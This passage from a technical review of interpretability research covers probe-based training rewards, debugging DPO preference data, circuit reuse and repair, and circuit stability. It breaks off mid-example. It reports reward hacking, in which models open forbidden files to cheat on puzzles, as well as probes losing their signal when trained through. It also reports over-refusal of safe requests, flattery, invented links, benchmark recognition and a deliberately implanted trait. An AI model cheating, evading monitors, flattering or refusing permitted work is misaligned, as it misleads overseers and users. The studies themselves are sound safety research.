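| Harmful answers | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

The original probe mostly kept working when its output was used only as a reward, but not when gradients were passed through it during training. Even then, the information remained in the activations. A new probe could detect it, but a developer who kept using the old one would miss it.

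Adding the internal reward nearly eliminated cheating on the puzzles, and honest solutions rose to between 96% and 98%. The effect carried over to chess puzzles that the model had not trained on. There, the original model opened a forbidden file in 30% of attempts, the ordinarily trained model in 99%, and the models trained with the internal reward in at most 0.4%. However, opening a file leaves a record that a program can check, so a simple penalty for opening it would not have required interpretability. Fel and colleagues did not test such a penalty, but they tried discarding the attempts that cheated, which worked in only one of three runs.

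For harmfulness, they calculated the reward with a frozen copy of each model. Harmfulness scores fell from about 0.7 to 0.01, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for Libon and colleagues' method. But the models also refused 14% to 20% of safe requests, compared with 2% to 10% with the other method. Ordinary training on preferences from a judge that reads only text reduced harmfulness less, but it preserved the original probe and left the models more willing to answer safe requests. With longer training on the internal reward, answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but were of little use.

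## Predicting what training data will teach a model

Goodfire's feature rewards change how a model learns during training. A developer can also predict what the data will teach and remove unwanted lessons before training starts. SAEs looked promising for this because they had already exposed accidental patterns in data sets, though they were disappointing as probes. In June 2026, Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* presented an SAE-based method, which the company is adding to its Silico platform.

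### How preference data shapes a model

A language model first learns to predict text, then usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers. Many developers follow this with preference training. Each example has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. A popular method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log r^+ - \log r^-]\big).$$

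Here $r^+$ is the probability that the model in training gives the chosen answer, divided by the probability that the model gave it before DPO, and $r^-$ is the same ratio for the rejected answer. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket rises to 1.39 and, with $\beta = 1$, the loss falls to 0.22.

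The formula ignores why an answer was chosen, so if the chosen answers are more accurate but also contain more bold text, DPO rewards both. Ai2 (2026), the non-profit institute that makes the OLMo language models, explains that hundreds of thousands of such choices add up to one signal about which behaviours to strengthen. Nobody can work out that signal just by reading the examples.

### Influence functions

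An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more. Suppose $f$ is an output of interest, such as the probability of a harmful answer. If example $z$ gets a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the training loss, $f$ changes by about

$$-\varepsilon\,(\nabla_\theta f)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

The term $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ describes how the loss on $z$ depends on the model's weights. The matrix $H$ describes how strongly the rest of the data resists a change in those weights, and $\nabla_\theta f$ converts the change in weights into a change in the output. If a model has a single weight, with $\nabla_\theta L(z) = 0.4$, $H = 2$ and $\nabla_\theta f = -3$, the output changes by $0.6\varepsilon$. When the loss is averaged over 1,000 examples, removing $z$ sets $\varepsilon$ to −0.001, which lowers $f$ by 0.0006.

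A model with 7 billion weights would need an $H$ with 49 quintillion entries, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC. These approximations can still give useful results. *CUPID* (2025), a study of robot learning, used influence functions to choose among human demonstrations and got its best results with about a third of the data.

Influence functions use a network's weights but don't identify its concepts, so they are a natural baseline for interpretability methods. They also require someone to specify the behaviour first, whereas Goodfire wanted to find behaviours nobody had thought to look for.

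### From features to predictions

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the full method. They applied it mainly to Dolci, the public set of about 260,000 preference pairs behind Ai2's OLMo 3 models:

1. They run each prompt and both its answers through a model that has finished SFT, and use an SAE to record which of about 65,000 features are active.
2. They sort the features into 814 groups that tend to be active together, such as features for religious texts.
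3. They sort the preference pairs into 512 groups by the features that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer was chosen.
4. For each group of pairs, they measure whether a group of features appears more in the chosen answers or in the rejected ones, and compare this with the rest of the data.
5. They keep the differences that point the same way in both halves of the data.

The fourth step subtracts one average from another:

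$$\Delta = \bar{u}_{\text{inside}} - \bar{u}_{\text{outside}},$$

where $u$ is positive if the features appear more in the chosen answer. Suppose that $u$ for refusal features averages −0.30 among pairs about crime fiction and −0.05 elsewhere. Then $\Delta$ is −0.25, and the researchers would predict that DPO makes the model refuse less when a request involves crime fiction. Subtracting the outside average matters because chosen answers may simply be longer, which makes many features more likely to appear in them.

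A second version of the method groups the features of the prompts and looks for changes in the answers to each kind of prompt. It can find a behavior that appears in only one context, such as flattery in answers about physics. In both versions, a language model writes a short description of each group so that people can browse the results.

### What the R² of 0.9 measures

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci. They collected its answers to Dolci prompts before and after DPO, and measured how much each feature group's activity had changed. The differences between chosen and rejected answers in the data accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes across feature groups (R² = 0.9).

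The figure concerns groups of SAE features, so it does not mean that nine out of ten predictions about the model's behaviour were right. The predictions and the measured outcomes came from the same SAE, so both would miss any change that it can't represent. The prompts came from the training data, so the figure may not hold for other kinds of prompts.

R² was only 0.58 for the version that starts from prompts, which found most of the strange behaviours. Many of its prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data.

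A strong result for broad features is also less surprising than it sounds, since DPO directly rewards whatever distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones. Counting bold phrases in the two sets of answers would probably also predict an increase in bold text. Goodfire argues that its method is better than having a language model read the data, because the language model has to guess what training will teach. That may be true, but Bhalla and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

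### Repairing weakened refusals

The most important prediction was that training on Dolci would make models less safe. In some of its preference pairs, the prompt presents a harmful request as fiction, the chosen answer complies, and the rejected answer is a refusal. On standard safety tests, models did comply with more harmful requests after DPO.

Bhalla and colleagues tried several repairs. Example filtering removes the pairs in which the chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses. Reward shaping keeps every pair but adds a term to the loss:

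$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ldots] + \lambda\,(s^+ - s^-)\big).$$

The bracket is the same as before, and $s^+$ and $s^-$ measure how strongly the activations for each answer point in a direction that represents refusal. A frozen copy of the SFT model supplies these scores. Each pair's effect on the model is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is everything inside the large brackets. Without the extra term, $\sigma(-m)$ starts at 0.5. Suppose $\lambda = -1$ and the scores differ by 2. If the chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses, the extra term is +2 and $\sigma(-m)$ starts at 0.12. If the chosen answer refuses and the rejected one complies, the term is −2 and $\sigma(-m)$ starts at 0.88. Reward shaping can therefore weaken a pair's effect or strengthen it, while filtering cannot strengthen it.

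The table shows the share of harmful answers on safety tests, followed by the share of safe requests that the models answered. The 70-billion-parameter model was trained on Tulu 3, a similar public data set, instead of Dolci.

| Model | Harmful, before DPO | After DPO | Filtering 5% of pairs | Reward shaping | Safe requests answered, before DPO | After DPO | Filtering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
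| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% | 88.8% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 84.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 89.6% | 98.0% | 93.2% | 80.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% | 90.0% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 96.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% | 88.4% | 97.6% | 94.0% | 85.6% |

The repairs kept most of DPO's benefits. On a set of reasoning and mathematics tests, OLMo 3 7B scored 54.1% before DPO, 62.9% after it and 64.0% with reward shaping. Llama 3.1 8B gained less from DPO and kept about two-thirds of that gain. But reward shaping left three of the four models answering fewer safe requests than before DPO. Filtering was more balanced. It brought harmful answers down to the pre-DPO level or below in every model, and all four still answered more safe requests than before DPO.

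Steering during training was less reliable. It is meant to supply a behaviour artificially so that training doesn't have to teach it. In the 70B model, steering on the chosen answers lowered the harmful rate only from 19.7% to 17.9%, while steering on the rejected answers lowered it to 8.8%. The refusal vector also became less effective in the models trained with steering on the chosen answers. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the model learns to counteract an intervention that conflicts with its data. This is similar to the concern about training through a probe.

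The results are good evidence that the repairs work, but weaker evidence that they required interpretability. The comparisons did not include a text-only filter, although refusals are easy to recognise from their wording. In one pair that Bhalla and colleagues print, the whole rejected answer is "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request." A search for such phrases might find many of the same pairs. The SAE helped to find the problem, but the repairs instead used a simple refusal direction, calculated from average activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

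SAEs were more useful in an experiment on formatting, in which Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop DPO from increasing one habit at a time, such as bold text, emoji or tables. The most effective methods were reward shaping and token filtering, which removes only the affected words. Most versions also reduced the other formatting habits, because probes for bold text partly detected formatting in general. Methods based on SAE features affected the other habits less, but they also reduced the target habit less.

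### Behaviours that the repairs did not remove

The method found four narrower problems in Dolci, and none of the repairs came close to solving them. After DPO, Llama 3.1 8B invented many more web links when people asked for resources on sensitive topics. It flattered people who asked nonsensical physics questions. It wrote more enthusiastically in a genre of fan fiction in which characters bathing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. It also got better at identifying a benchmark from a description, which could make test results less trustworthy.

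The table gives results on 100 prompts for each behaviour. The text filters used plain word or pattern searches, while the group filter removed the pairs that the SAE method had grouped together. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | Text filter | Group filter | Best reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links, total | 37 | 412 | 354 | – | 399 |
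| Praise in physics answers, scale of 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | – | – | 1.80 |
| Correctly named benchmarks | 8% | 25% | – | 28% | 23% |
| Fan-fiction features, scale of 1 to 7 | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 3.91 | – |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and it reversed about 15% of the increase. Interpretability helped to find this fault, but the best repair was to remove the 9,732 pairs whose chosen answers contained links, which required only an ordinary pattern search.

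Bhalla and colleagues think these behaviours are hard to remove because they combine several concepts and because other parts of the data teach similar things. For example, the earlier SFT data contained an even larger group of the fan-fiction stories, so removing the preference pairs still left many such stories in the model's training. General flattery was already high before DPO and changed little after it, so ordinary tests missed the increase in flattery in physics. By contrast, reward shaping easily made a model more playful, or more poetic in creative writing.

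Goodfire also deliberately trained a fault into a model. The researchers rewrote about 5% of the SFT answers to mention goblins and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with ones that favoured goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions. All four kinds of repair greatly reduced this. The fourth, inoculation prompting, instructs the model during training to mention goblins, so that it associates the habit with the instruction and drops the habit when the instruction is removed.

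Goodfire writes that its method both identified and removed the goblins. But in the experiment Bhalla and colleagues describe, the researchers already knew the trait and built a goblin direction from examples written for the purpose, so it is a fair test of removal but not of discovery. Goblins are also easier to remove than most habits because they depend on a particular word. For vaguer traits such as overconfidence, removing individual words worked less well than the other repairs.

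### Tracing a known behaviour to its data

If developers already know what went wrong, they can search for the training examples that caused it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a fault in the older OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model still refused harmful requests on their own but complied when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

The researchers took 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. For each one, they subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, then averaged the differences into a single behaviour vector. They did the same subtraction for the chosen and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 preference pairs. They suspected that the pairs whose difference pointed in nearly the same direction as the behaviour vector were mainly responsible for the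 change.

Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeating DPO reduced the harmful behaviour by 63% without lowering scores for mathematics or instruction following. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs reduced it by 78% but slightly lowered the mathematics score. Many of the original labels were probably wrong. The ranking also linked the behaviour to four of the 20 language models that had generated the data, and removing all the data from those four reduced it by 84%.

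The researchers compared the probe with a gradient-based method related to influence functions and a language model that rated how toxic each answer was. The probe did best when they removed 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives beat it when they removed the smallest number. Scoring the whole data set cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the language model.

These figures leave out the work of building the probe. To find suitable prompts, the researchers generated 8,000 candidates and sampled 100 answers to each, with and without the formatting instruction, from the model before and after DPO. The language model that served as the judge also scored these 3.2 million answers. Judging the training set required it to process only about 756,000. The probe therefore takes much less computation than the judge only if a developer already has it or can build it from fewer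 examples. Because the method also needs a model that has already gone through DPO, it can help diagnose a fault after training but can't be used to predict one.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) connect probes to influence functions. They measure a training example's influence on a direction that represents a concept, rather than on one particular answer as an ordinary influence function does. They found that simple probe scores approximate this calculation with similar accuracy and are more than ten times faster. This supports using probes in place of gradients, but does not show whether probes are more accurate than a language model that reads the text.

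In one direct test, they were not. In 2026, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture made a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Rosser and Lee then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method of choosing | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
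|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The judge found nearly all the bad examples without access to the model's internals. The probe came second but cost much less, so it may still be the better choice for a very large data set.

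### When filtering makes no difference

Finding the training examples most relevant to a behaviour may not help if the model would learn it without them. Rosser and Lee tested this on seven habits that OLMo 3 7B develops during SFT, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, leaning politically liberal and telling people their feelings are valid. They removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each method ranked as most responsible, then retrained the model. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random.

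Only about 0.2% of the training examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model use them less. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text. When Rosser and Lee trained the model only on programming problems, most of the habits still appeared.

Refusal was the main exception. Filtering reduced it, and training on programming problems alone did not produce it. The model began refusing again when the programming data also included the examples that Rosser and Lee's methods had linked to refusal.

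The researchers suggest that the model had already learned most of these habits as parts of an assistant's character, and that almost any SFT data brings out the whole character. An earlier stage of OLMo 3's training included a lot of assistant-style text. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a version of the model without that stage, which supports their explanation.

To save money, Rosser and Lee adjusted only a small set of added weights and used about 1% of the SFT data. Their model gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo model. Some of the apparent habits may therefore reflect how consistently a model acts as a chatbot. A full training run might give different results.

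Rosser and Lee's finding need not conflict with Bhalla and colleagues' success in reducing bold text, because the two studies had different goals. Bhalla and colleagues tried only to undo the increase caused by DPO and counted a return to the SFT level as complete success, while Rosser and Lee tried to prevent the habit from appearing during SFT. A developer may be able to stop preference training from exaggerating a habit without being able to remove the habit itself.

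The best results on OLMo 2 and Dolci also concern refusal. Those repairs are valuable, but they are weak evidence that a developer could control other behaviours by choosing data in the same way.

### Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI

Goodfire could trace faults to individual pairs because Ai2 publishes its preference data, training recipes and intermediate models. If a company keeps these private, researchers can do the same only if it gives them access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. OpenAI says they will independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, and it plans for them to work in a secure environment on its premises.

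The agreement shows that OpenAI considers Goodfire a credible assessor. It is not evidence that predictive data debugging works on OpenAI's models, and debugging training data is not one of the three subjects OpenAI lists.

The amount of access is also in dispute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

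## Repairing one task with a circuit found on another

Goodfire's researchers had to investigate each fault they found in a model's training data separately. If a model uses the same parts for several tasks, a researcher could study one task and use the results to repair another. The best-known attempt began with a circuit that completes a sentence with the right name.

### How GPT-2 small chooses a name

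GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads in 12 layers, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild* and tested the model on 100,000 such sentences. It gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

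To find the heads responsible, they used path patching, which changes what one component passes to another along a chosen route and leaves the other routes alone. They started at the output and worked backwards until they had an explanation with three main steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred.
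2. Inhibition heads act at the last word, "to". They bring this record to the last position, where it reduces the attention that later heads pay to "John".
3. Name-mover heads also act at "to". They attend to the earlier names and copy what they attend to, which is now mostly "Mary".

Induction heads help with the first step, but here they signal the position of the repeated name instead of predicting the word that followed it. A head's usual role therefore does not fully determine what it does in a particular circuit.

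The whole circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all other heads with averages, the right name kept 87% of its lead. But the circuit does not include everything the model can use. When they removed all the name movers, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. In the worst case, the circuit's lead and the full model's lead differed by 3.09, almost as much as the original lead.

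The explanation still led to a successful prediction. If the model looks for a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding one about John instead lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues accept that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. Orgad and colleagues class the work as exploratory research that recommends no specific action.

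### The same heads in a different task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the same heads in a task about colours. In a typical prompt, there is a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on the table, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil. The prompt also contains one solved example, which shows the model that it should answer with a colour.

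GPT-2 small did badly at this, so they used the next size up, GPT-2 Medium, after confirming that it has a similar circuit for names. The larger model always answered with one of the three colours in the question, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Guessing among the three would give 33%.

The two circuits begin and end the same way. In the colour task, one group of heads detects that "pencil" occurs twice, and mover heads at the end copy a colour. Between these steps, the colour circuit uses heads that Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers, which signal to the movers which object the question is about. When the researchers stopped these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads left it at about 50%.

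The two circuits contain 32 heads between them, and 25 of these (78%) belong to both. Of the other seven, three are content gatherers found only in the colour circuit. The remaining four, found only in the name circuit, are three inhibition heads and a negative mover, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to.

This overlap is unusually high. Of the 18 components GPT-2 Medium uses to complete a phrase like "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a plausible date, only three are also in the name circuit and only four are in the colour circuit. Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because it seemed to need a similar strategy to the name task, so 78% is not an estimate of how much two typical tasks share.

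Of the four heads missing from the colour circuit, the inhibition heads were still active, but they attended to all three colours and to the answer in the solved example, so they did not favour the right colour over the wrong ones. The negative mover put most of its attention on the first token, as heads often do when they are not contributing to the output.

Merullo and colleagues then made these heads behave as they do in the name task. While the model ran, they forced each head to split its attention at the last token equally between the two wrong colours. Unlike model editing, this did not change any weights.

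| Heads changed | Accuracy on the colour task |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention caused no new mistakes, and it changed the mover heads as expected from the name circuit. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

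### What the repair proves

Someone has to know the right colour to direct the heads to the wrong ones, so the method can't help with a question whose answer is unknown. Using the right answer also makes a large improvement easy to achieve. The negative mover lowers the score of any word it attends to, so directing it to the wrong answers should help even if the two tasks have nothing else in common. Since the model always chose one of the three colours, directly lowering the scores of the two wrong ones would probably correct nearly every mistake.

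The result for the inhibition heads is more informative because these heads work mainly by redirecting the mover heads. It is good evidence that part of the name circuit can do the same job in another task if it receives the right signal. But Merullo and colleagues did not compare their intervention with fine-tuning or with adding more solved examples to the prompt, either of which might have improved accuracy without revealing the answer to each test question.

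The repair may also be hard to repeat in larger models. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads in each task with the strongest direct effect on the output. GPT-2 Large had five heads on both lists, and GPT-2 XL had none. Five of the name-task heads in GPT-2 XL still played similar roles in the colour task, though they were not in its top ten. The strategy may therefore carry over to a larger model, but researchers would have to find the heads again and might not find the same ones in both tasks.

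### Repair between circuits that share few parts

One circuit may help another even if they share few components. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (Desai and Pendharkar, 2026) tested this in Qwen2.5-7B, which is about 20 times the size of GPT-2 Medium. In each task, the model has to name the item one or two steps forwards or backwards in a cycle, such as the days of the week, the months or the letters of the musical scale. For each of seven tasks, the researchers found a circuit of feed-forward neurons in a single layer. The median overlap between two tasks' circuits was only 12%.

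They then switched off one task's circuit while the model worked on another. For example, they could switch off the month neurons during a question about weekdays, then fill those same neurons with activations from a question about months. They measured the repair as

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{off}}}{M_{\text{full}} - M_{\text{off}}},$$

where $M$ is the right answer's lead over its closest rival. If switching off the neurons cuts the lead from 4 to 2 and the new activations raise it to 3, $R$ is 0.5.

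The repair worked much better when both questions asked for the same step. For example, activations from "two months after January" should help with "two days after Monday" more than activations from "one month after January". Across 42 pairings of tasks, $R$ was 0.65 higher on average when the step matched. The activations therefore encode an operation that also works in other tasks, even though the circuits mostly consist of different neurons.

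However, Desai and Pendharkar repaired only damage they had caused themselves, on questions the model could already answer. They leave open whether a model's natural mistakes come from applying the wrong operation. They also tried Llama 3.1 8B, but too few of its tasks and circuits qualified for a proper comparison.

### When an intermediate answer comes too late

Merullo and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 Medium can't direct its inhibition heads properly because they act before the model has finished identifying which object the question is about. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of a similar problem in larger models. It studied two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model must first identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono.

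They tested six Llama and Pythia models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. To see what an activation represented, they inserted it into a separate prompt that led the model to describe it in words. The intermediate answer, such as John Lennon, usually appeared in the early layers at the last token of "Imagine". The final answer appeared in later layers at the last token of the question.

This order could cause mistakes. If the model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his wife, even if earlier layers do. The evidence from timing alone is mixed. On average, the intermediate answer first appeared later for questions the model got wrong in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two.

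Biran and colleagues therefore tried to correct the model's wrong answers with a method they call back-patching. They ran a question through the model, recorded an activation at a later layer, and ran the same question again with that activation inserted at an earlier layer. The earlier layers could then use information that had not been available to them the first time. The table shows the share of wrong answers that back-patching could correct, counting only questions for which the model could answer both steps separately.

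| Model | Patching at the end of the first step | Patching at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 63.2% | 61.8% |

These figures overstate what the method could do in practice, because they count a mistake as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs. If each pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by luck, independently of the others, the share of mistakes "corrected" would be

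$$1 - 0.999^{496} \approx 39\%.$$

The pairs are not independent, so this only illustrates how much choosing the best pair can inflate a result. Luck probably doesn't explain everything, because in Llama 2 13B, patching at the last token worked best when an activation was copied from a high layer to a low one, as expected from Biran and colleagues' explanation.

Under the same rule, any harm to answers that were already right would not show up. Biran and colleagues report that 100% of these stayed right, but this means only that at least one pair of layers preserved each answer. A fair test would choose one pair using some questions and apply it to others, including questions the model already answers correctly. Biran and colleagues leave the choice of layers to future work and say that back-patching is not yet practical. They expect chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out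 its intermediate steps, to improve answers far more.

### Whether a circuit survives a change of wording

A repair based on a circuit is much less useful if the model uses a different circuit when someone rephrases the question. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the name circuit in GPT-2 small on sentences where it should fail, in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. One version adds "Mary was happy" before John gives away the drink, so both names occur twice. Another also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times. The table gives the right name's lead in each case.

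| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit alone | New circuit for this prompt | Connections in new circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | – | 110 (original circuit) |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 | 120 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 | 130 |

The original circuit did better than the complete model on the harder sentences, but only because of how researchers test circuits. They isolate a circuit by replacing all activations outside it with averages. This removed the information that "Mary" was also a repeat, so the duplicate-token heads could detect only the second "John". The circuit then suppressed "John" every time, which was always correct.

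When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits, they found the same 26 heads and all 110 original connections, plus 10 or 20 more for the extra occurrences of "Mary". The heads generalised well, but the three-step explanation did not, because it gives no rule for choosing between two repeated names. One early head seems to influence the choice by favouring the name that came first, and the model did better when that name was Mary.

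More recent work, which finds circuits automatically, reports less stability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement, such as choosing a singular verb after "The book on the table". In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups depending on the sentence template, and the groups barely overlapped. The name task also produced different circuits for different templates. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that how circuits vary between prompts also depends on the model. GPT-2 small's circuits for names split mainly by the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's split by finer differences in wording.

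Wu and colleagues argue that this could make models inherently hard to steer through their circuits. People can phrase a task in countless ways, so researchers cannot check every circuit or reliably predict how an intervention will work on a new wording. Training a model to use fewer connections did not clearly solve the problem.

Other results are more encouraging. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined the circuits that Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B use to rate text. Rewording the instructions changed these circuits about as much as using a new sample of data. Renaming the labels in the prompt, a seemingly trivial change, reduced the overlap between circuits by a further 10 to 25 percentage points. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found that a circuit for subject-verb agreement worked about as well on most altered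 sentences as on the originals, but not when an adverb came before the verb.

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure stability. Nainani and colleagues averaged over many prompts, while Wu and colleagues compared individual prompts. Automatic methods also keep only the most important connections, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) explains that this can turn small fluctuations in importance into large differences between circuits. Some components may still be stable across circuits. In the circuits for rating text, the components overlapped by more than 45% in every test, even when the connections between them had changed more. This overlap in components matters for repairs like Merullo and colleagues', which act on whole heads.

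Measurement can't explain all of the variation, because the name circuits also fall into separate families when researchers compare only their components. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) sensibly concludes that nobody should assume a circuit will work, or fail, in a new setting.

### Using a circuit to predict mistakes

When a model stops using a circuit, that can warn of a wrong answer. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compared sums written in digits with the same sums written in words. When a model did not use its circuit for digits on a problem in words, it almost always got the answer wrong. Using the circuit did not guarantee a right answer, so the method predicts failure more reliably than success. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2025 result that models generalise better, for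 example to longer inputs, if they use consistent circuits across variants of a task.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, developed a more direct test called counterfactual simulation. In the name task, the important variable is whether the repeated name came first or second. They trained a method to find the part of Llama 3 8B's activations that represents this variable. To check the model's answer to a new prompt, they copied that part of its activations into the model's runs on several prompts it had already answered correctly. If those answers changed as they should given the new prompt's correct value, the model had probably computed the variable correctly, and its answer to the new prompt was probably right.

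They tested this on five tasks, each with two changes to the prompts that made the model less accurate. When they switched the names to another language, for example, accuracy on the name task fell from 98% to 83%. Counterfactual simulation distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence and 0.607 for an ordinary probe on the last token. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten tests, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

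On familiar prompts, ordinary probes often did as well or slightly better, so the advantage came mainly from unfamiliar ones. Researchers had hoped to get the same advantage from SAE features, but mostly failed. Huang and colleagues' method differs by selecting activations according to their effect on the model's answer. It did worse than the model's confidence, however, when they lengthened the prompts in an instruction-following task. Confidence had an AUC of 0.93 there, against 0.86 for counterfactual simulation.

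The method also requires a researcher to propose how the model solves the task and then find the relevant variable. For general-knowledge questions, Huang and colleagues could describe only the multiple-choice format, and the method had a smaller advantage. Each check takes several extra runs of the model. A developer could use the result to send doubtful answers to a person for review, but the method does not correct them.

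## Moving features and steering vectors between models

The colour-task repair and counterfactual simulation each involved only one model. New models appear every few months, and repeating an investigation on each takes a lot of work. If a steering vector or a dictionary of features from one model also worked in another, researchers could study a small model and apply the results to a large one. The two networks would have to represent similar concepts, and researchers would need a way to translate between their activations.

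### Why separately trained networks might share features

Two language models that learn from similar text have the same prediction problem to solve. Both will predict better if they can tell French from English or a question from a statement, so training should lead both to represent these differences. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, turn this idea into a simple model. Suppose that a text $x$ corresponds to a vector $u(x)$ in a large space of features that any good model would find useful. Each network has too few dimensions for the whole space, so it keeps a compressed version:

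$$h_A(x) = P_A\,u(x) + b_A, \qquad h_B(x) = P_B\,u(x) + b_B.$$

If network A keeps all the information that network B keeps, some matrix and a constant offset will turn A's activations into B's. A small model probably discards more information than a large one, so mapping from small to large should lose some information.

Two models can do the same calculation but store a concept such as "French" in different directions, so their raw numbers would not match. This is possible because nothing ties a concept to a particular direction. In principle, an engineer could rotate every vector in a model's residual stream and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, and the model would give the same answers.

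### Fitting a map between two models

The usual remedy is to run both models on the same texts and record an activation $x_i$ from the first and $y_i$ from the second for each token. Researchers then choose the matrix $W$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \|W x_i + b - y_i\|^2.$$

They multiply a steering vector $v$ from the first model by $W$ and add the result to the second model's activations. The offset $b$ cancels because a steering vector is the difference between two averages, and the mapping adds $b$ to both.

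Suppose that each model's activations have only two entries. On three texts, model A produces $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and model B produces $(5,2)$, $(3,1)$ and $(3,2)$. The following map fits all three exactly:

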